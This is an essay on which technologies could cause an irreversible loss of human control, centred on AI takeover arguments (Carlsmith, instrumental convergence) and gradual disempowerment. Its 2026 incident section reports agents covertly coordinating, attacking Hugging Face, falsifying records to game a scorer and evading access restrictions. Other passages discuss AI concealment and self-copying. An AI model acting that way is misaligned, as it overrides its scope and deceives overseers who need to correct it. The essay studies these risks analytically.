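# Which transformative technologies could cause an irreversible loss of human control, and how soon

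## What irreversible loss of control means

An irreversible loss of human control is a change after which people can no longer steer their own society and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Researchers have named several technologies as possible causes. Most of the discussion is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The others are engineered organisms, brain implants, genetic enhancement of human abilities, whole-brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would), and molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that positions molecules or atoms under programmed control).

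Writers on loss of control rarely agree on what "control" is. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no workable definition of loss of control in the literature on AI, defence, aviation or nuclear safety. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even authors who discuss the loss at length do not first establish what people stand to lose. They propose that control means setting goals one could plausibly attain and then attaining them reliably, where the outcome also depends on somebody's effort. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, or winning a fair lottery.

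On their account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the parts of the organisation they rely on must work towards roughly the same goals. Control therefore comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody in particular. For example, a government can control a situation that its citizens do not.

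A society is in control when its people can decide, through their institutions, what happens to them and can correct decisions that turn out badly. The ability to correct matters more, because societies often make bad decisions, and one that can notice and reverse them is still in control in this sense.

Some theorists reply that nobody ever had this ability. They argue that political systems behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines, and that an outsider can disturb them but never command them. Chin and colleagues answer that an actor who understands how a system responds and can reliably move it towards a desired outcome has real but imperfect control. That seems right. The objection also goes too far, because if no society has ever been in control, the word "control" cannot describe the real difference between a country that can vote out its government and one that cannot.

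### Technology, society and survival

People can lose control of a technology without losing control of their society. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, reactors at Fukushima failed and released radiation. Japan's institutions still functioned, evacuating the surrounding communities, and were largely responsible for keeping exposures low. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, puts the projected deaths from radiation at roughly zero, though the upheaval of the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people.

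People can also lose control over their society without anyone dying. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagines a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses advanced surveillance or mind-control technology to make its government immune to revolt. The technology in this scenario works as its owners intend. Bostrom compares the outcome to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

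Extinction would end human control, but it is distinct from loss of control. An asteroid could cause extinction without any technology being involved. A person could also cause it by deliberately releasing a destructive self-replicator, a machine or organism that copies itself using materials around it, but the weapon would then have done what its user wanted.

Chin and colleagues observe that authors tend to imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing influence over the world, without showing concretely how. Arguments about the other technologies can have the same gap. A laboratory escape or a runaway machine is only the first step in a case for irreversible loss of control, and the remaining steps need their own evidence. People could also lose control without anything else gaining it. For example, AI could disrupt human institutions enough to disable them, perhaps slowly.

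Definitions of loss of control differ on how permanent the loss must be. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal loss of control over AI, reports a scale from Apollo Research with three grades. "Deviation" covers harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded" loss covers severe damage that people could contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, requires somewhat less than permanence, namely that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Because nobody can prove that a situation will last forever, a practical standard lies between these two and counts a loss as irreversible when people have no realistic means of undoing it, even if a lucky accident conceivably could.

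### Existential risk

Bostrom's paper supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of question. He sorts risks in a grid by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). He leaves a third dimension, probability, out of the grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
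| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The last cell contains existential risks, where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom uses "terminal" for risks that leave their victims either dead or irreversibly crippled in their capacity to live as they wish. His examples include a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement. Even a horrible outcome can be "endurable" in his sense. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be a global endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover, while the same empire with no prospect of ending would be a global terminal risk.

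He then divides existential disasters into four kinds. Only the first kind, "bangs", requires sudden extinction. In "crunches", human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, his word for a stage with capacities far beyond present human ones. In "shrieks", somebody reaches that stage but achieves only a narrow range of what would have been desirable. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

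Existential risk and irreversible loss of control overlap heavily, but they are different ideas. Bostrom defines existential risk by the loss of what humanity could have become, while loss of control concerns who makes the decisions. If the technical obstacles to posthumanity turned out to be insurmountable, Bostrom would call the result a crunch, a type of existential disaster, yet people might still run their own affairs. Conversely, a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, might govern kindly and wisely and preserve humanity's potential. If nobody could overrule it, people would still have lost control, and they would have no remedy if it stopped being kind.

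Bostrom argues that societies cannot learn to handle existential risks by trial and error, as they have with car accidents, epidemics and even world wars, because the first error leaves no opportunity to learn from it. The same argument applies to any loss of control that people cannot undo.

### Singletons and lock-in

Bad rule has often given way in the past. To explain why it could last forever, most later work uses a concept from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

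A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a powerful AI, or an emulated human mind that had enhanced itself until it dominated everyone else. Bostrom also includes a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favor one another. A singleton may be very diverse internally, and he sees advantages in one because it could stop arms races and solve other coordination problems that rival states cannot. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

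A singleton is dangerous because there are no outside societies to help correct its mistakes. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, inventions made elsewhere filter in, and better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind-control technology could let a singleton block challenges from within too, which might make it perpetually stable. He concedes that widespread cryptography might make some centralised forms of singleton harder to establish.

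Lock-in is the more general term for a state of affairs, such as the rule of one group or system, that can maintain itself indefinitely against attempts to change it. A post on the forum LessWrong titled *what is lock in* collects several definitions. One counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, which seems too wide because it would include things that nobody has tried to change. The physicist Jess Riedel, whom the post also cites, ties lock-in to a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose values never change. AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Riedel's definition is too narrow. A singleton that holds real elections has locked in its own existence but not its policies, and Bostrom himself notes that a static social equilibrium might block progress permanently without any world government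 to enforce it.

### Does rule by a few people count?

If a small group chose the goals of the first superintelligence and used it to rule the world permanently, the system would still be under human control. The scenario would therefore not count as loss of control under the wording of the International AI Safety Report, which describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control". Bostrom, however, includes it among his "shrieks", a category of existential risk, because the whole future might then reflect only the idiosyncratic values of the system's owners or designers.

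The narrower usage is reasonable. Analysts commonly sort AI risks into misuse, structural risks and misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. They usually put loss of control under misalignment, and they put a dictator with an obedient AI under misuse. The two risks also call for different remedies. Making AI systems more reliably obedient would reduce the danger from a runaway system but could increase the danger from a dictator, whose human subordinates might refuse orders that an obedient AI would carry out.

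But that is a reason to distinguish the two causes, which may still produce the same result. The framework of Chin and colleagues clarifies the disagreement because it requires specifying who has control. When a small group rules, it keeps control while everyone else loses it, and it makes little difference to them whether they are ruled by a machine or a committee they cannot remove. If control over society means that people can decide through their institutions and correct bad decisions, then rule by a few is a loss of control, and it is irreversible when the rulers can keep everyone else from ever undoing it. An ordinary dictatorship does not meet that condition, because it can fall.

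### The Collingridge dilemma

If a loss of control cannot be undone, it makes sense to steer the technology early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why this is hard. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

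Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 anyone could have altered how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were easy to list, but the car was very difficult to change. Technologies become difficult to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. They also acquire defenders, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses the firms and other groups that grow up around a product and have an interest in its continuing.

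Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little expense. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much of that ability is worth paying for. He thinks prediction is a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

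The historical record supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes long success in managing inventions that cause harm through familiar physical processes, since even a disruptive product doesn't change the underlying chemistry. Civil aviation and nuclear power have also been managed successfully, even though their failures are hard to predict, because engineers built in several layers of protection and competent organisations run a limited number of facilities. Pollution regulation has usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up. According to the article, this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

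That condition separates these technologies from the car. In Collingridge's late stage, correction is expensive and slow, but people can still act. If the harm is itself a loss of control, there may be no late stage, because the people and institutions that would have corrected the problem no longer can.

### Six questions for any technology

The following questions help to tell a technology that could cause an irreversible loss of control from one that is merely dangerous.

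1. Is it physically possible?
2. When could it arrive?
3. Does it pursue goals of its own?
4. Can it copy itself or spread?
5. Does it act faster than people can respond?
6. Can people withdraw it afterwards?

Whether a technology is possible and when it could be built are separate questions, since the laws of physics may permit a machine that engineers won't be able to build for a century. Goals matter because a system that pursues them can work around obstacles, including the people trying to stop it. Copying matters because a single release may then be enough, with no factory to close. Speed matters because institutions that need months to sense, decide and act cannot control events that take hours. Withdrawal matters because of the extreme case of Collingridge's problem, in which a technology is so entrenched by the time its harms are clear that no one can remove it.

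A technology can contribute to an irreversible loss of control without having all of these properties. A surveillance network has no goals and does not reproduce, but the unshakeable world government Bostrom describes depends on one. When a technology has no goals of its own, we have to examine the people who control it.

Nuclear weapons show that the answers can differ. They have existed since 1945. Before the first test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this is impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. Warheads do not pursue goals, hide from inspectors, resist dismantling or copy themselves. Building more takes rare radioactive isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify, which is why Bostrom expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be harder to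 regulate. States can still imitate one another, and he warned that future arms races might produce arsenals larger than those of the Cold War.

Bostrom judged that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war, because a false alarm leaves so little time to find the mistake. He argued that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, but that an all-out war might bring down civilisation, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it if earlier generations had already used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach.

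Nuclear weapons are physically straightforward to dismantle, but abolishing them is politically very hard because a government that disarms first exposes itself to any rival that does not. More than a decade after the Cold War ended, Bostrom still described the American and Russian stockpiles as huge. The world's supply of plutonium had by then grown to about two thousand tons, roughly ten times the amount in warheads. All of the resistance to abolition comes from people and the states they run, and people can in principle negotiate.

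## AI systems that escape or resist human control

An advanced AI system, unlike a nuclear warhead, might resist people who tried to withdraw it. In an AI takeover, AI systems that nobody controls gain power over humanity and keep it. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable AI system with the wrong objective could plan around the people trying to correct it.

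The argument for expecting a takeover is that companies build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems are useful, but training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If it is capable enough, people won't be able to stop it. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

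### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in the real world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what they would gain by holding power over people. His premises cover the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

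| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that would not but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
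| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. An irreversible loss of control requires only the first five premises to be true, regardless of what the machines then do with their power.

Multiplying the probabilities shows how much has to go wrong, since six premises at 90% each would yield only 53%. But the method can mislead, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Someone reluctant to call anything nearly certain will get a lower answer just by splitting the argument into more steps. People may also underrate the later premises because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith tried a version with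 only three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. When he used low and high estimates for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In 2021 much of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether anyone would build such systems. He thought collections of specialised programs might do the work instead, without any of them planning on its own. That doubt has weakened. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives about a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment. The remaining disagreement is about what goals the systems would have, how far they would go in pursuing them, and whether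 people could stop them.

### Does training produce the intended goals?

Carlsmith uses "misaligned" for behaviour that is unintended but competent. By this definition, an employee who successfully steals from the company is misaligned, but one who gives a bad presentation is not. Developers risk producing misaligned AI because they don't write a system's goals into it directly. They adjust the system until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, and more than one set of goals can produce a good score.

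Sometimes the measure used to reward a system is wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), collects examples, including a system that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In other cases the measure is fine, but the system learns a goal that only happened to go with it. A system that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

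The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, has warned about AI for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like present methods.

Thorstad objects that this conclusion requires an extreme degree of misalignment. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To take over, a system would have to place so little weight on avoiding human disempowerment that it would accept that outcome to achieve another goal. He says the known failures are far less extreme, and many involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions and morality much better than those systems do. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everybody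 with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

This test shows only that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, not that the model will act on that judgement when it is stuck on a hard task. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, described below, agents recognised in their own reasoning that an attack was unethical and outside their assignment, and joined it anyway. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, however, because breaking into a company's computers is much less extreme than accepting the end of human self-government.

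*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalising the bad behaviour developers see may teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely, because power-seeking often brings results that people reward. However, developers may not need a system that would never seek power under any physically possible circumstances, which Carlsmith thinks would be very difficult to build. They may only need one that never does so in the circumstances it actually meets. He thinks this might not be that hard, since developers can also limit a system's abilities and surroundings, and this is largely why he gives his third premise a probability of only 40%.

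### Why power helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the central argument in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, he reasoned from microeconomics that any efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, will tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these tendencies, because being disabled would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any objective.

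Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same few instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued for the sake of something else. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring better goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized why survival is an instrumental goal: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

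Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions (rules that assign a score to each outcome) tend to lead to states that keep many options open. A system that has been switched off has no options left, so the best strategy under most reward functions is to stay on. However, developers do not pick reward functions at random, so the result may not hold for the ones that training produces.

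Carlsmith gives a small example from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, although OpenAI had not rewarded them for doing so.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, rejects the idea that AI systems would try to escape or resist human control. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people wrongly connect intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have a survival instinct because they evolved, but AI systems did not evolve, and intelligence alone does not create such a drive.

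They are right about instinct, but the argument for instrumental goals doesn't depend on it. For a system that can make plans, staying switched on may be a step in most of them. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, gave roughly this reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The same article casts doubt on some of the evidence. Hinton had cited a test in which a chatbot seemed to try to survive. The researchers had instructed it to promote renewable energy at all costs, then supplied an email explaining that the company was shutting it down for doing so and how it might copy itself to another server. Because the test supplied both the motive and the escape route, it is weak evidence of what a system would do unprompted.

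A more serious difficulty is one of degree. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Only the last of these supports a takeover, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that there is a general incentive to resist human override, concedes that we can't predict behavior from an incentive without knowing how strong it is.

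Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position that seems the best supported. He finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This exception is important because a weak system that tries to seize power will probably fail and face correction, so even a badly misaligned one has reason to cooperate, but that reason weakens as its chances improve. The good behaviour of today's systems is therefore limited evidence about the behaviour of much stronger ones.

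### Could people stop it?

MIRI's argument that AI could overpower humanity starts with the claim that AI progress won't stop at human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Human brains could not easily evolve to be larger because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, but engineers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more processors.

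All this makes it likely that AI can surpass individual people, but overpowering everybody at once is harder. Carlsmith notes that a system better than any human scientist might still be weaker than human organisations with the best available technology, including other AI systems that work as intended. A system seeking power would need computing hardware, money, and either workers or automated machinery. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and much scientific research takes laboratories and time. Activities on this scale are difficult to hide. For these reasons, he estimates only a 40% chance that AI systems that had caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would go on to leave humans permanently powerless.

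People could also lose control to many AI systems that compete with one another, even if no single system became dominant. Chimpanzees are similarly powerless against humans, although no one human rules the world.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a technology like others, whose effects on society will take decades. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, and argue that drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks that there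 is work to do, but "we're on track".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes nearly every part of this view. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that its progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that people can rely on controlling AI systems through monitoring and restrictions without making sure that the systems have acceptable goals.

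History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary businesses, which have usually taken a long time to reorganise around an invention. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if the danger arises inside the companies that develop AI. Chan and colleagues note that these companies use their most capable systems internally before anyone else can. The companies have also already delegated much of their own research to these systems. A later section discusses how quickly this could increase the systems' abilities.

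### What would make the loss permanent

Some people expect that humanity could never take back control from a superintelligent system whose goals were incompatible with human goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the extinction doctrine, although it also covers permanent subjugation. The paper distinguishes it from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to command it and dominate everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect the loss of control to be permanent because AI systems can be copied, act quickly and can conceal what they are doing, and because people come to depend on them.

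The most obvious obstacle to regaining control is that an AI system could copy itself. Carlsmith writes that if a system had made enough back-up copies, people might be unable to destroy them all without something as extreme as shutting down the internet or every existing computer. Chan and colleagues warn that future systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form persistent networks that are difficult to contain. Hardware requirements limit this danger, because a model that can run only in a few large data centres has few places to copy itself to. The danger will grow if capable models come to need less computing power or if suitable computers become common.

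The faster an AI system acts, the less time people have to respond. A group of agents can coordinate an attack over a weekend, while a government may need weeks to establish who is responsible. Speed could allow a system to copy itself or seize important infrastructure before anyone intervenes, though speed alone does not make a loss of control permanent.

Concealment could delay the response much longer. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly wasn't yet worth the risk of detection. Carlsmith adds that this calculation could change suddenly, for example if other AI systems had already disrupted society. People would then discover many failures at once, without earlier warning.

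People could become so dependent on AI systems that shutting them down would do too much harm, even if it remained technically possible. This is Collingridge's problem of entrenchment again. If AI systems ran the electricity supply, the banks and much of the government, switching them off could cause a disaster. A system seeking power might encourage such reliance, but people could also create it on their own, so control might pass to AI without a takeover.

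People usually hope that smaller failures will give a warning first. Carlsmith calls these "warning shots" and thinks some will probably occur, since weaker systems are more likely to misbehave in situations where people can catch them. Serious accidents can provoke a strong response, as when nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. Societies have also largely refrained from cloning humans.

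Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it unwise to rely on this. Developers may treat only the symptom. For example, penalising a system for lying may train it to tell only lies that they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remains. Some companies or governments may press on regardless because the rewards are large, which puts pressure on their more cautious competitors. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still an unsolved problem decades later.

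### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity problems when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR worked with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

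Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of errors in the test. They began looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept false solutions, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their assignment. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader picked out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

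The episode fits the theory of instrumental goals fairly closely. Nobody had told the agents to gain access to another company's systems, recruit one another or alter records of their own actions. They did so because it helped with the task. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale, and the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the scorer rather than people.

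Self-preservation, however, was less prominent than the popular version of the theory would suggest. Some agents risked their own chances of success, and in several cases crashed or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. This supports Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems lack a survival instinct. Omohundro's reasoning would also predict this behavior, since he holds that survival matters only as far as it serves the goal.

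A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also stressed that its models had no malicious intent. As far as anyone can tell, that is true, but it is not very reassuring, because the argument that AI could take over is based on a system causing harm while competently pursuing some other goal, which doesn't require malice.

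The models did not try to gain lasting power, and people regained control. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The incident would be a "deviation" on Apollo Research's scale, the mildest grade. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

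Still, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Luck may also have helped. Many of the attacking agents stopped on July 12 because their runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended together. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, the last day METR's investigation covered.

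OpenAI chose that date and agreed with METR on which questions the inquiry would cover. One LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI for demanding overly restrictive terms. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the main model involved and had to rely on AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read most of the transcripts. Their account is good evidence that the agents exceeded their authorised scope but much weaker evidence about how far beyond it such agents would go.

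Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was also affected. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped another training run after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

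These decisions show that developers can still withdraw their systems, and sometimes will even when that means giving up a product. They could because the agents ran on computers that the companies controlled and because nobody yet depended on an unreleased model. The September incident came after OpenAI had paused once, which suggests that the first round of corrections had not solved the underlying problem. That is some evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful, but almost none for or against his fifth, that power-seeking would grow until people could no longer reverse it.

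One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This may be too pessimistic, since further incidents had come to light by the end of September. But if reports become rarer, developers will need to find out whether their systems have improved or have only become better at avoiding detection. In July the agents wrote out their reasoning, which investigators could read, but a future system may not leave such a record.

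## Gradual transfer of power to AI and its owners

People could lose control of their society even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI, each of which would make sense to whoever made it. It would not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

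Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. They think it may matter more that these institutions need people. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the secret police on his side. Every society so far has had this need, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

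AI could end the economy's dependence on people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people provide most of the work and most of the demand. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave much less work for them to move to.

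Employers would have reasons to replace workers with AI even if it did the work no better. A person needs years of training, and hiring one brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and few comparable rules apply to it. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to be automated, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and speed up automation.

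Wages might give no warning of this transfer of power. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes for the economy. In "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

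If people still own the companies, the profits belong to people, even if only to a few of them. Absolute disempowerment, in which these owners lose out too, would also require AI systems to control the spending in practice. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise, and some systems might effectively own themselves. That is possible, but relative disempowerment requires much less to go wrong, and it is already a loss of control if people cannot reverse it.

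### A state that stops needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens have less power over it because they pay little tax. Some invented figures illustrate how a democracy might drift into the same position. Only the starting share of wages is realistic, since it is close to the American share.

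| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits and other income | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue (30% of all income) | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Government payments to citizens | 0 | 40 |
| Revenue left for everything else | 30 | 50 |

In one scenario, automation triples the national income and halves total wages. The government taxes the new profits and pays some of the money to citizens, whose total after-tax income rises by about 45%. The government also has more left to spend, so hardly anyone has reason to object. But about two-thirds of citizens' income now comes from a government that could stop paying it. A general strike, which would once have threatened most of the government's revenue, would now barely affect it because the AI systems would carry on working.

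Next, a neighbouring country automates its armed forces, and the government does the same to avoid falling behind. It buys drones and surveillance systems, which replace soldiers and police officers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. Ministers use AI to draft laws and decide cases because it is quicker and cheaper. They still sign the laws, but they rely on AI to explain them.

Then an unpopular government postpones an election. Before automation, officials could have stalled, workers could have gone on strike and soldiers could have stayed in their barracks. Now few of them remain to refuse, and the surveillance systems identify the organisers of a protest before it starts. The owners of the AI companies still have some influence because the government depends on their profits for revenue, so it will take more care to please them than to please the voters.

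Nobody in this example tries to take power until the last step, which does not follow automatically from the others. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how a government is funded. Rentier states have also still needed workers and soldiers. Iran's oil-funded monarchy fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral. An automated state might need neither, so automating force is more dangerous than the change in revenue.

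### Why one institution may not correct another

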